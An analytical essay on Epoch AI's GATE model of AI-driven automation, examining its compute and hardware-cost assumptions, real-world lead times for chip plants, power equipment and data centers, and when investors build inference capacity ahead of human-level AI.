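N_i = C_i / R_i

C_i is the compute per year that the planner assigns to the task, and R_i is the compute per year that it takes to match one human. This is the earlier calculation of AI workers, with a separate requirement for each task. With default settings, the requirement is

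R_i = max(1, T_i/C_T)^2 × 10^(15 + 9i)

The second factor is the minimum, which rises from 10^15 FLOP a year for the easiest task to 10^24 for the hardest. Epoch AI based the lower figure on an early program for recognizing handwritten digits and the upper one on an estimate for the human brain, multiplied by 10 to 100. The upper figure equals about 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s, three times what Cotra assumed for a human-level model. A task in the middle of the scale needs 10^12 FLOP/s. The simulation starts with 10^28 FLOP a year for running AI, enough for 320 million workers on the middle task or 10,000 on the hardest.

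The first factor represents the tradeoff between training and running AI. T_i is the training compute the task requires, and C_T is the largest training run so far. If the largest run is ten times too small for a task, AI can still do it, but each worker needs 100 times as much compute to run. The model caps this penalty at 100,000, so a training run can be up to about 316 times too small.

AI therefore becomes able to do the hardest task long before it can do it with little compute. The default value of T_i for that task is 10^36.5 FLOP. Epoch AI took this number from Cotra, who assumed 2020 algorithms. The model measures compute in terms of 2025 algorithms, which makes the threshold stricter. The tradeoff lets AI do the task after a training run of only 10^34 FLOP, but one AI worker then needs 10^29 FLOP a year, ten times all the runtime compute at the start of the simulation. If the planner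 then used 10^34 FLOP a year to run AI, all of it on the hardest task, there would be 100,000 workers. If training compute and yearly runtime compute both grew to 10^36.5 FLOP, there would be 3 trillion.

So the model allows for a gap between capability and deployment, and readers need to know which of the two a date refers to. In a footnote to *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025), two of the model's developers, explain that full automation in their results means the point when AI can perform any task, whether or not it performs them all. Their date is therefore for the arrival of the capability, unlike Davidson's "readily automate".

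Golub asked for a clearer justification of the tradeoff. Developers usually charge more per token for their largest models, so a larger model saves compute on a task only if it solves the task much more directly. The forecasting model also leaves out the extra compute needed to run a very large AI on an easy task.

### What speed costs

*GATE* represents the difficulty of building hardware quickly through adjustment costs. Let Q be the existing stock of hardware, H the amount that a dollar buys when nobody is in a hurry (both in FLOP per year), and x the hardware added in a year as a multiple of the stock. The planner pays

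cost = Q/(c·a·H) × ((a·x + 1)^c − 1)

The constant c sets how steeply costs rise, and a is a period in years that sets how soon they start to matter. Without adjustment costs, the same hardware would cost x·Q/H. Dividing the first amount by the second gives

cost multiple = ((a·x + 1)^c − 1) / (c·a·x)

If a is one year and c is 3, the lowest values Epoch AI considers, then adding as much hardware in a year as already exists (x = 1) costs (2^3 − 1)/3, or 2.3 times what it would cost without the rush. Adding three times as much as exists (x = 3) costs (4^3 − 1)/9, or 7 times. Epoch AI's defaults, with a at two years and c at 4, make building quickly even more expensive.

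| Hardware added per year, relative to the stock | Lowest values (c = 3, a = 1) | Defaults (c = 4, a = 2) | Highest values (c = 5, a = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 8.4 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 10 | 156 |
| 3 | 7 | 100 | 6,200 |

The first row is the amount needed to keep capacity constant, because the model's hardware loses 30% of its capacity every year. Epoch AI bases this rate on the Titan supercomputer, whose chips lasted 2.8 years on average before failing, although replacements installed later lasted longer. At 30% a year, hardware that isn't replaced shrinks to about a third of its original capacity in three years. Investors therefore lose money to depreciation if they buy too early, and they face higher adjustment costs if they buy in a rush.

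The planner's best response is to spread purchases out. With the defaults, halving the pace from x = 1 to x = 0.5 cuts the average cost multiple from 10 to 3.75. The cost multiple on the last chip, (a·x + 1)^(c − 1), falls even more, from 27 to 8.

Epoch AI's documentation illustrates the constant a with a case in which c is 2, a is one year and the planner invests an amount equal to the whole stock within a year. According to the documentation, adjustment costs consume about 70% of the money. But under the formula, 27% is lost and the other 73% becomes hardware, so the documentation seems to have the two shares reversed.

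The equation also gives the cost of closing a shortfall. To expand the stock 1,000-fold at a steady rate over t years, x must be ln(1,000)/t + 0.3, where the 0.3 covers replacement. With the default values, the hardware costs about 10 times the unhurried price if the expansion takes ten years, 27 times if it takes five, 71 times for three and 980 times for one. With the lowest values, the one-year expansion costs only about 25 times the unhurried price.

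In this model, the planner can add hardware at any speed if it pays enough, and new hardware enters service as soon as the planner pays for it. A growth ceiling, by contrast, rules out some speeds at any price. Epoch AI did use construction times when it chose the constants. It set the constant a to two years because a study of 635 chip plants found that builders typically took between 1.6 and 2.2 years to get a plant into production. But the equation uses those two years to raise the price rather than to add a delay.

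The view based on lead times also differs on scale. Second and Ho expect waits to lengthen as projects get larger. In *GATE*, the cost multiple depends only on growth relative to the existing stock, so the multiple is the same for doubling today's stock as for doubling one a thousand times as large.

The planner's foresight makes it less important to model the delay in getting hardware. A planner who knew that chips took three years to arrive would order them three years sooner. The planner can't do this for the start of the simulation, when it inherits hardware built by less farsighted investors. Hardware for 2026 would have needed to be ordered in 2023.

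The default costs look too high for the growth rates the industry has already managed. In the model, the 3.3-fold yearly growth that Emberson estimates for the world's AI computing power requires an x of about 1.5 and costs 21 times the unhurried price. Yet Epoch AI calculated the unhurried price from the $30,000 to $40,000 that an H100 sold for when the stock was growing at about this rate. Buildings, networks and power add to the cost of a chip, but they don't multiply it by twenty. Nobody has expanded the stock at x = 3, so there are no prices to compare with the bottom row of the table.

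Golub called the assumptions about adjustment costs controversial and wanted the paper to explain why it uses this formula. The paper acknowledges that electricity supply, chip manufacturing capacity and other infrastructure could limit growth in ways that rising costs do not fully capture.

### Investing $25 trillion at once

With the default settings, the planner spends enormous sums on AI from the start. The *GATE* announcement of March 2025 reported that the planner assigns AI 20% of the world's output, nearly $20 trillion a year. In June, Potlogea and Ho put the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, or 24% of output. Epoch AI estimates that major AI companies spent about $200 billion in 2024.

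Potlogea and Ho explain the result by how much full automation would be worth. Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all their work would capture much of that. Spending now can pay for itself many times over if it brings full automation forward by even a few years. The planner therefore shifts money from ordinary capital to chip plants and data centers long before AI earns much.

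The steep cost curve makes the sum even larger. At high speeds and with c at 4, doubling the pace of construction costs about 16 times as much. Suppose the existing stock is 10^28 FLOP a year, as at the start of the simulation, and all AI investment goes into hardware. Investing $200 billion gives an x of 1.3, and investing $25 trillion gives an x of 5.4, so the planner spends 125 times as much money to get about four times as much new hardware. If suppliers could not deliver faster at any price, the planner could not have spent most of that money in 2025.

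Epoch AI also doubts the number. The announcement called the immediate jump in spending unrealistic and recommended reading the results qualitatively. Potlogea and Ho write that it is "not entirely clear to us" why the model and actual investment differ so much. They suggest that investors may expect regulation or heavy taxes on AI profits, may not know what it will cost to automate physical work, or may be following one another. They also consider the model's default forecast of 23% economic growth in 2027 extremely unlikely.

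They still take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. This evidence is weak. The model's estimate of first-year investment is off by a factor of about a hundred, so the model could be wrong about the value of AI, the cost of speed or both. The argument behind the result is stronger than the figure. If full automation is worth tens of trillions of dollars a year, investors who expect it soon have reason to pay several times the usual price for early delivery.

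### Investors who are unsure

The most obvious difference between the planner and an investor is that the investor does not know what AI will be able to do. *GATE* has an optional setting that makes the planner uncertain about this too. The planner assigns probabilities to several possible futures, each with a different limit on the share of all tasks that AI can automate. The futures look identical until AI reaches the lowest limit. If automation continues past it, the planner rules out the future with that limit and raises the probabilities of the others.

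Potlogea and Ho gave the planner a 50% chance that AI would never automate more than 30% of tasks and a 50% chance that it would automate them all. They also turned on a setting that reduces the payoff from research, because companies capture only part of its benefits. Together, these changes cut initial investment from 24% of world output to about 15%. The research setting alone barely changed investment, probably because it doesn't apply to chip purchases, so most of the drop comes from uncertainty about automation.

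Fifteen percent of world output is still about $16 trillion, or 80 times what companies spent in 2024. Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* describes the same pattern, in which more than a fifth of yearly output goes back into AI even when it is uncertain how much work AI can automate. It also lists calibrating the model with real-world data as work still to do.

This test leaves out the uncertainty that matters most to anyone ordering hardware in advance: when human-level AI will arrive. Every possible future follows the same curve up to its limit, so the planner always knows how much compute the next step will take. Real investors do not know whether human-level AI will arrive in 2028 or 2040, and hardware built for 2028 will have worn out long before 2040. Epoch AI's own range for the training requirement, 10^33 to 10^41 FLOP, is wide enough to make building too early a serious risk.

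According to Epoch AI's documentation, the setting also assumes that automation always reaches the highest limit the planner considered possible, so the planner can be too cautious but never too optimistic.

Competition could instead increase investment. Golub notes that in a market where the winner takes nearly everything, companies may invest more than is good for society to secure a monopoly. In such a race, investors could do some of the early building that the planner would choose, even without the planner's foresight.

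### Whether runtime compute changes the results

In a review of the model, Greenblatt asks whether including inference compute changes the results. The question is central to the disagreement about the deployment gap, because a forecaster could leave inference compute out if it never caused a delay.

According to the documentation, the settings that matter most in Epoch AI's experience are the training compute for full automation, the range of training compute over which automation rises, and the returns to research on hardware and software. The list does not include the runtime requirement per worker or the adjustment costs. Epoch AI planned a sensitivity analysis to establish this more firmly. If the list is right, those two settings may matter less because the planner has foresight and always builds in time, so it rarely runs short. They could matter far more with investors who react late.

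Greenblatt also notes that the model has no separate share of compute for research experiments, which in Greenblatt's view use more compute than either training or useful inference. If so, fewer chips are available to run digital workers than the model assumes.

The sharpest objection comes from Greenblatt, who could not see how the model handles the possibility that AI substantially changes how fast people can build chip plants. Greenblatt calls the model's assumptions on such questions "fatal" because they amount to ignoring AI that is faster or better than humans. Greenblatt spent about three hours on the review and skimmed some sections, but the equations support the objection. The constants a and c stay the same throughout the simulation. As AI takes over more work, the economy grows and the planner can pay more for speed, but expanding at a given pace costs the same multiple after AI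 can do every task as it did in 2025. The model therefore probably makes fast construction too easy in its first years, when real orders would have to wait, and too expensive later, if AI turns out to be good at building.

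## How long chip plants, memory, power equipment and data centers take to build

The main example used a lead time of three years in the gap formula. The actual lead time depends on how far up the supply chain new orders reach. An AI chip needs a plant to make its processor, another to make its memory, a packaging line to join the two, and a data center with enough electricity. Companies and market researchers published lead times for most of these stages in 2025 and 2026.

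### Chip plants

The owner of a new chip plant has to get permits, build and equip the plant, and then raise its output to the planned level. Historical data mainly cover the building stage. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) measured the time from the start of construction to first production for roughly 635 plants built on new sites between 1990 and 2020, and found an average of 682 days. *GATE* bases its two-year constant on these plants. In the last decade of the data, plants in Taiwan took an average of 642 days, or 1.8 years. Plants in the United States took 918 days, or 2.5 years, up from 665 days in the 1990s.

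These averages may be too low for the plants that AI needs. Four very large plants in Taiwan took an average of 731 days, and the United States built none of that size. The averages also leave out permits. Epoch AI notes that US federal environmental reviews averaged about 4.5 years between 2010 and 2018, but it expects them to be less of an obstacle in the current political climate.

TSMC gives similar figures for construction today. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a new plant takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up. That is three to five years from the start of construction to full output, not counting permits.

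Much of this time passes after the building is finished. TSMC (2026) reported in January that it had finished building its second Arizona plant and would install the machines during the year. According to 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese-language report on the company's October call, installation was still under way, and volume production would start in the third quarter of 2027. That is about a year and a half after TSMC finished the building, even though the company had brought the date forward. In January, TSMC was still applying for permits for its fourth Arizona plant while building the third.

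The dates in company announcements can make construction look faster than it is. In October, TSMC announced an extra plant in Tainan, Taiwan, that would start volume production in the first half of 2028, less than two years later. But TSMC already has a cluster of plants there, and a company can start planning and preparing a site long before it announces the plant.

Wei also gave a longer figure, five to seven years, in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). This includes the time to develop a new manufacturing process, so it does not apply to a buyer who wants more chips of a kind TSMC can already make.

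TSMC plans to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, compared with a total of $101 billion in the previous three years. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, expects this year's spending to add little to output in 2026 and only slightly more in 2027, according to the market research firm TrendForce. Until the new plants open, TSMC is increasing output at existing ones by raising productivity and converting machines from an older process to its 3-nanometer process, which many AI chips use.

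Manufacturers wait 12 to 18 months for lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon, but this adds nothing to the total construction time if they order early enough. TSMC plans its orders with suppliers well in advance, and in July 2026 it foresaw no bottleneck in its expansion plans. A much larger expansion might need more machines than ASML can make. An analyst on the July call said ASML had just announced plans to increase its capacity for the most advanced machines in 2028.

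### Packaging, memory and finished chips

High-bandwidth memory consists of stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor and supply it with data. Advanced packaging joins the stacks and the processor into one unit. In July, Wei said that TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that "it limits my customers' growth". He welcomed a competing packaging technology that could meet some of the demand.

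TSMC's plans give some idea of how long new packaging capacity takes to build. In January, the company was still applying for permits for its first packaging plant in Arizona. In April, it was building a pilot line for a new packaging method and expected production "a couple of years later". Packaging is cheaper to expand than chip production. TSMC spends 10% to 20% of its investment budget on packaging, testing and some smaller items combined, and 70% to 80% on its advanced manufacturing processes.

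The evidence on how long memory capacity takes to build is less direct. Wei said in July that memory makers were earning gross margins of 86%, and TSMC had reported in April that high memory prices were hurting sales of computers and phones. Both are signs of a shortage. In VerWey's data, chip plants in South Korea, where the largest memory makers are based, took an average of 620 days to build. New memory capacity therefore probably takes at least 1.7 years to build, plus the time to ramp up production. Some memory stacks also have a bottom layer that TSMC makes with its 3-nanometer process, so these stacks compete with processors for space in the same plants.

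Epoch AI's figure of about six months for buying finished AI chips applies to orders filled from existing plants' output. An order that required new plants would take far longer.

### Transformers, turbines and grid connections

A large data center needs transformers to lower high-voltage electricity to a level it can use. *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*, by the energy research firm Wood Mackenzie, puts the average lead time for power transformers at about 50 weeks in 2021 and 120 weeks in 2024. The firm's later survey, *Making the connection* (2025), found an average of 128 weeks, or 2.5 years, in the second quarter of 2025, down from 138 in the first. Transformers that connect power plants to the grid took 143 weeks, and switchgear, which controls and protects circuits, took 44.

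Waits reported in 2026 vary with the type of transformer but don't appear to have changed much. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* reports more than 12 months for most power transformers and more than 24 for the largest. Fayyaz (2026), in *24+ Month Lead Times*, gives well over 24 months for large units in most major markets and close to 36 to 48 months for some specialized ones. Before the pandemic, large units took 7 to 14 months. In S&P Global's *No peak demand in sight for booming power grid demand* (2026), the head of Hitachi Energy, the largest transformer maker, put waiting times at up to 40 months.

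Power transformers are still in short supply, although their prices have risen 77% since 2019, according to Power Magazine. Manufacturers cannot increase production quickly because they need new machines. An executive at Hitachi Energy told pv magazine that factory equipment can take two to four years to procure (*Global energy transition hits a hardware bottleneck*, 2026). Manufacturers also need special steel and engineers trained to design transformers for individual projects.

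Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) write in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, a SemiAnalysis article, that data center developers deal with these waits by ordering transformers before they start building, turning to Chinese manufacturers, and paying deposits to hold a place in the queue. A deposit gets one buyer a transformer sooner but makes another buyer wait longer, because it doesn't increase the factory's output. Expanding production can take two to three years. Hitachi Energy, for example, announced a new plant in September 2025 and expects to open it in 2028.

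Connecting to the grid takes 7 to 10 years in several metropolitan areas, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. This is the longest wait at any stage, but developers can avoid it by choosing another region, paying a utility to build a power plant for them, or generating electricity on site. On-site generation often requires gas turbines, which also have lead times of several years. GE Vernova, a major turbine maker, has sold out its main equipment lines for the next three to four years.

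### Data centers and the 122-day exception

Builders typically need 12 to 18 months to construct a large data center, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). The whole process, from buying land to handing over the finished site, can take more than four years.

Even a fast project can run well behind schedule. In March 2025, the developer DataOne planned to deliver the first 50 megawatts of a data center in New Jersey for the cloud company Nebius within four months. The outer structure went up quickly, but some suppliers delivered late, and installing the cooling and electrical equipment took much longer than expected. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that this first phase took 10 to 11 months, which they still consider very fast.

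xAI needed only 122 days for Colossus, where a project of that size would normally take about two years. xAI skipped most of the construction stage by converting an existing warehouse. It did not need a new chip plant either, because its roughly 100,000 H100s were only 5% to 10% of what TSMC made in 2024. Since 122 days is far less than the usual wait for a large transformer or a grid connection, xAI must have avoided the ordinary queues for at least some of its electrical equipment and power. Knuhtsen and colleagues think it probably uses transformers and circuit breakers from Sieyuan, a Chinese manufacturer.

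A company can install chips within months if it has a building, a power source and enough money to buy some of the chips that existing plants produce. This doesn't increase the world's supply of chips, and other companies could not all do the same at once.

The table lists the lead times for each stage.

| Stage | Time | Date of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip plant in Taiwan, construction to first production | 1.8 years on average | 2010–2020 | VerWey |
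| Chip plant in the United States, construction to first production | 2.5 years on average | 2010–2020 | VerWey |
| New leading-edge chip plant, construction | 2 to 3 years | April 2026 | TSMC |
| Ramp-up of a new chip plant | 1 to 2 more years | April 2026 | TSMC |
| Lithography machines | 12 to 18 months | 2025 | Epoch AI |
| New packaging method, pilot line to production | About 2 years | April 2026 | TSMC |
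| Memory plant, inferred from all South Korean chip plants | 1.7 years, plus ramp-up | 1990–2020 | VerWey |
| Order of finished AI chips | Tens of weeks | 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Gas turbines | 3 to 4 years | June 2026 | Knuhtsen and colleagues |
| Power transformers, average | 128 weeks | Second quarter of 2025 | Wood Mackenzie |
| Large power transformers | Over 24 months, some 36 to 48 | March 2026 | Fayyaz |
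| Expansion of transformer production | 2 to 3 years | June 2026 | Knuhtsen and colleagues |
| Grid connection in congested areas | 7 to 10 years | June 2026 | Knuhtsen and colleagues |
| Data center, construction only | 12 to 18 months | February 2026 | Axios |
| Data center, land purchase to delivery | Can exceed 4 years | June 2026 | Knuhtsen and colleagues |

### From the decision to running chips

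Adding up the rows would greatly overstate the total wait, because many stages can run at the same time. A company can build the data center while TSMC builds the chip plant, and order transformers before either has a foundation. Other stages have to happen in order. Machines can only go into the chip plant once the building is finished, the plant has to make processors before anyone can package them with memory, and the data center cannot run the chips until it has power.

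Suppose a company decides on 1 January 2027 that it needs chips from a new plant in the United States. If permits and site preparation take a year, construction starts in January 2028. Construction and equipment take 2.5 years, the American average for 2010 to 2020, so production begins in mid-2030. If packaging, delivery and installation take another six months, the first chips start running at the beginning of 2031, four years after the decision. The plant takes another year and a half to reach full output, so chips made at the full rate start running in mid-2032, 5.5 years after the decision.

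The company prepares a data center over the same period. It orders transformers immediately, and they arrive in mid-2029. It spends 2027 on land and permits and the next 18 months on construction, so the building is also ready in mid-2029. After six months of installation and testing, the data center can receive chips at the start of 2030, a year before any are available. All these steps, counting 18 months for the lithography machines, would take 11 years if the company did them one after another.

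The data center has only a year to spare. If the company waits for its permits before ordering transformers, it uses up the whole year. If it needs gas turbines and they take four years, they arrive at the same time as the first chips, and the company still has to install them. With a seven-year wait for a grid connection, the chips would have no power until 2034.

If the chip plant were built in Taiwan, the data center would take longest instead of the plant. Assuming permits are already in hand, construction of the plant would take 1.8 years and the remaining steps six months, so the first chips would be ready after 2.3 years, while the data center would take three years.

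These results suggest that three years is a reasonable lead time for expanding production at existing sites, but too short for new plants in the United States. In the main example, raising the lead time to four years, the time until a new plant's first chips are running, increases the gap from 4.4 to 4.9 years. With a lead time of 5.5 years, the time until the plant's full output arrives, the gap is 5.6 years, about the same as with no new orders.

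### How much of the capacity planned for 2026 is late

News reports in 2026 claimed that up to half of the year's new data center capacity would be late or canceled. The numbers come from Sightline Climate, which tracks announced projects. In February, it counted 140 projects due to open worldwide in 2026, with a total capacity of at least 16 gigawatts. About 5 gigawatts were under construction, and the other 11 showed no sign of construction. Sightline expected 30% to 50% of that capacity to be late, according to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed*. In 2025, 26% of 110 projects were late.

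Sightline's forecast that 30% to 50% will be late is more optimistic than its count of capacity under construction. If only the 5 gigawatts under construction opened on time, 69% of capacity would be late. Sightline therefore assumes that some projects without visible construction in February would still open by December, although building usually takes 12 to 18 months.

Later headlines added little new evidence. In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) attributed the estimate to another firm, Currence, but the totals, the amount under construction and the range of expected delays were the same as in February.

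Knuhtsen and colleagues object that Sightline's count includes many projects that never had a realistic chance of opening in 2026. Some developers announce a site before they have permits, customers, financing or equipment. They also think the count misses a lot of real construction. According to a version of the claim for the United States, about 5 of 12 planned gigawatts were under construction, but Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than 5 gigawatts.

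SemiAnalysis sells its own data center forecasts, so it has an interest in discrediting rival counts. Still, over six months, its forecast for the capacity that large cloud companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1%. Its forecast for sites that other companies build and lease out changed by less than 5%.

Even if Sightline is right that 30% to 50% of the 16 gigawatts due in 2026 will be late, 8 to 11 gigawatts would still open on time, more than the nearly 6 that opened in 2025. A forecast of labor substitution also depends on how late the projects are, which the share of late projects doesn't show. A slip from December to February, for example, would hardly change the deployment gap.

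Sightline blames power constraints, equipment shortages and local opposition for delays. A quarter of the projects on its list had not disclosed how they would get electricity. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) also mentions a shortage of workers and cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that only 50% to 60% of planned capacity will open within two years.

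These problems can combine, as they did at a data center campus for Oracle in New Mexico. The developers planned to generate electricity on site with gas turbines, but state regulators received about 7,000 public comments and postponed their decision on the air permits. Oracle then switched to fuel cells, which still needed a new gas pipeline. A state agency refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and federal regulators opened a full review. Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect the first power in 2029. In June 2026, Oracle was still telling investors that delivery would begin in the first half of 2027.

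### What limits growth now, and what would limit a tenfold expansion

Chip supply seems to limit the industry as a whole, although power is the most common explanation for late data centers. Wei asked cloud companies about electricity before TSMC set its 2026 budget. He said in January that one had replied that it started working on its power supply five or six years earlier, and that TSMC's chips were now the bottleneck. In April, Wei expected supply to remain very tight through 2027, and by July packaging had become a limit too.

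Wei is cautious about customers' demand forecasts because they add up to more than the market is likely to need. TSMC therefore checks the progress of data centers, including their buildings and racks, to make sure its chips will not sit in storage. If a lack of electricity were holding back the whole industry, unused chips should be piling up and new orders slowing down. Instead, TSMC raised its 2026 revenue growth forecast from above 30% in April to about 44% in October. For now, chip production and packaging appear to limit how fast the industry grows worldwide, while access to power affects where the chips go and delays individual sites.

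A tenfold increase in chip production would require many new leading-edge plants. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, already brings in 66% of TSMC's revenue. If TSMC gave this category all the capacity it now uses for phones, cars and other products, the category would grow by only about half. AI chips could also displace other processors in the category, but AI data centers need many of those processors too. TSMC has nearly 25 construction projects under way, but these may not be enough for a tenfold increase.

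Power equipment would probably become a limit soon afterwards. Without more efficient chips, a tenfold increase over 2025 would mean opening almost 60 gigawatts of data centers a year. For comparison, the highest demand recorded on the Texas grid is about 85 gigawatts. Manufacturers would have to build new transformer factories first. If that took two to three years and each large transformer then took 7 to 14 months, as it did before the pandemic, the first ones would arrive after about 2.6 to 4.2 years. That is close to the four years a new American plant takes to produce its first chips. Developers who can't get a grid connection can use turbines or fuel cells, or build in another region, but they have no comparable substitute for leading-edge chips. Chip plants and the machines inside them are therefore the most likely limit on a tenfold expansion, unless AI or robots speed up construction.

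## Whether inference capacity is built before human-level AI exists

Hardware lead times delay the use of human-level AI only if companies wait until it exists to order the hardware. Companies are already ordering hardware years ahead, largely for services they expect to sell before anyone has human-level AI. Those orders may also provide enough capacity to run human-level AI, depending on how far ahead the companies will commit money and whether their suppliers and lenders agree.

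### Orders so far

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Fitzgerald's growth rates imply spending of about $250 billion in all of 2024 and $114 billion in the third quarter of 2025, so the total for 2025 was probably a little over $400 billion.

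| Year | Capital spending by the four companies | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About $250 billion | Fitzgerald's growth rates |
| 2025 | A little over $400 billion | Estimate from the same growth rates |
| 2026 | $720 billion to $740 billion | The companies' guidance in October |
| 2027 | About $1 trillion | Fitzgerald's expectation |

The companies have not given totals for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" than in 2026, and Google expects its spending to "increase significantly". Some of the money is not for AI. About a third of Amazon's third-quarter investment, for example, went to parts of the company other than its cloud business, AWS.

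If the four companies spent a trillion dollars in 2027, their spending would grow by a little over a third that year, down from about three quarters in 2026. If chips keep getting 30% more cost-effective each year and take the same share of the budget, the companies would add about 1.8 times as much computing power in 2027 as in 2026. By comparison, the amount of computing power added worldwide each quarter has recently grown 2.5-fold a year.

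Signed contracts cover more years than annual budgets. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg count of more than $3 trillion in future commitments by these four companies and Oracle. These consist of $1.3 trillion in leases that have not started and $1.9 trillion in orders for equipment, energy and other things. The total is a poor measure of how much hardware will arrive soon, because some leases run for 30 years and some of the money is for consumer devices or content. The trend is more informative. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has committed more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier.

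To reserve their suppliers' capacity, companies sign many of these contracts long before they need the goods, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis of nine technology companies, summarized in 凤凰网科技's *AI军备竞赛成本被低估* (2026).

Nvidia does the same with its own suppliers. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, according to secwatch.observer's summary of its regulatory filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). These commitments are growing faster than its sales. Its revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier, and $107.6 billion of it came from data centers. Nvidia expects about $130 billion in the next quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

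Nvidia expects a gross margin of 71% to 72% next quarter, so the products it sells for $130 billion will cost it about $37 billion. At that rate, the $390 billion in commitments would cover roughly 2.6 years of costs. If costs instead rise by 20% every quarter, as Nvidia's revenue just did, the commitments would cover about a year and a half.

### Reasons not to wait

Much of the new hardware can earn money as soon as it starts running. Quarterly revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew 48% in a year to $33.2 billion, according to InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026). Amazon believes its cloud business, AWS, can grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Someone who accepts Amazon's forecast has a reason to build data centers even without a view on when human-level AI will arrive.

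Companies also fear losing the market to a rival that builds first. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts that spreading the investment over 25 years would be more convenient, but that the opportunity would not last that long. Such remarks are weak evidence of what drives the spending, because executives have to justify it to shareholders. The companies' accounts are better evidence. Amazon, Google and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter, meaning they invested more cash than their businesses brought in. Fitzgerald found no sign that any of them plans to invest less in 2027.

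Developers can also order the equipment that takes longest to obtain before they have a customer. In January 2025, the oil company Chevron, the investment firm Engine No. 1 and GE Vernova announced plans to power data centers with seven large gas turbines (Fortune, 2025). In April 2026, the turbines were already on order, but Chevron was still negotiating with Microsoft (Fortune, 2026). On 22 June, Chevron announced a 20-year contract for a plant in West Texas with a capacity of about 2.67 gigawatts (Chevron, 2026).

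The public announcement of the turbines came almost 17 months before the contract. The order may predate the announcement. Joulent, the power development arm of Engine No. 1, secured the turbines "years before signing customers", according to Argus' *Early gas turbine bet key to Chevron-Microsoft deal* (2026). Joulent's chief financial officer called the early purchase of turbines and high-voltage equipment critical to winning the deal.

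Chevron expects to deliver the first power in 2028. With the current wait of three to four years, turbines ordered in June 2026 would have arrived between mid-2029 and mid-2030, so the early order probably saved at least a year. The order did not commit anyone to the whole project, and Chevron did not plan to make its final investment decision until the end of 2026.

### Building now or waiting a year

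A simple example shows when it pays to build early. On 1 January 2027, a firm is considering a data center that costs $10 billion and takes two years to build. The firm thinks there is a 25% chance that human-level AI will arrive on 1 January 2029, and expects to know by 1 January 2028 whether that will happen.

If the AI arrives and the data center is ready, the firm earns $20 billion over the life of the hardware, after running costs. If the firm waits until 2028 to order, the data center opens in 2030, after the most profitable year is over, and the firm earns $14 billion. If the AI does not arrive, a data center ordered in 2027 runs weaker AI and earns $7 billion, while a firm that waited builds nothing. The example ignores interest.

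With p as the probability that the AI arrives, the expected profits in billions of dollars are

build now = p × (20 − 10) + (1 − p) × (7 − 10) = 13p − 3

wait a year = p × (14 − 10) = 4p

If the probability of human-level AI is 25%, building now makes an average profit of $250 million, while waiting makes $1 billion. Waiting is better because the firm avoids a $3 billion loss in the three cases out of four where the AI does not come. Building now is better when the probability is above one third.

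The firm could also copy Chevron and order only the equipment that is slow to arrive. Suppose it pays $500 million in 2027 to reserve transformers and turbines, and can then finish the data center within a year of its decision in 2028. If the firm builds, the deposit counts towards the $10 billion. Otherwise, the firm loses it. The expected profit in billions of dollars is 10p − 0.5 × (1 − p). The table gives the results in millions of dollars.

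| Probability of arrival | Build now | Wait a year | Reserve equipment, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1,700 | 400 | 550 |
| 25% | 250 | 1,000 | 2,125 |
| 50% | 3,500 | 2,000 | 4,750 |

Reserving equipment is the best choice in every row, and it beats waiting at any probability above about 8%. But it only helps if the firm can get chips within a year. One firm can usually do that by outbidding others. If every firm tries it, there will be enough chips only if someone has already built more chip plants, and firms can't reserve an unbuilt plant by paying 5% of its price.

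The result also depends heavily on what the data center earns without human-level AI. If weaker AI brings in $9 billion instead of $7 billion, building now beats waiting at any probability above 14%. If it brings in only $2 billion, the probability has to exceed 57%. Revenue from present AI therefore gives investors a strong reason to build hardware early, even when they think human-level AI is unlikely to come soon.

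### Investing in steps

In its post on lead times, Epoch AI argues that this kind of uncertainty will make investors expand in stages. A company would increase its compute tenfold, see what the new capacity earns, and then decide whether to do it again, rather than increase it a thousandfold at once. If the company starts with $1 billion of compute, it stakes about $10 billion on its forecast with a tenfold step, compared with about $1 trillion if it goes straight to a thousandfold increase. Expanding in stages also lets a developer find out how well an algorithm works at a larger scale before paying for hardware to run it at a far larger one.

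Building compute in stages takes much longer than ordering it all at once. Epoch AI's rule adds a year of lead time for each tenfold increase in spending, which gives about 2.5 years for $10 billion of compute, 3.5 years for $100 billion and 4.5 years for $1 trillion. A company that ordered each stage only after the previous one opened would take 10.5 years to reach $1 trillion, compared with 4.5 years if it ordered everything at once.

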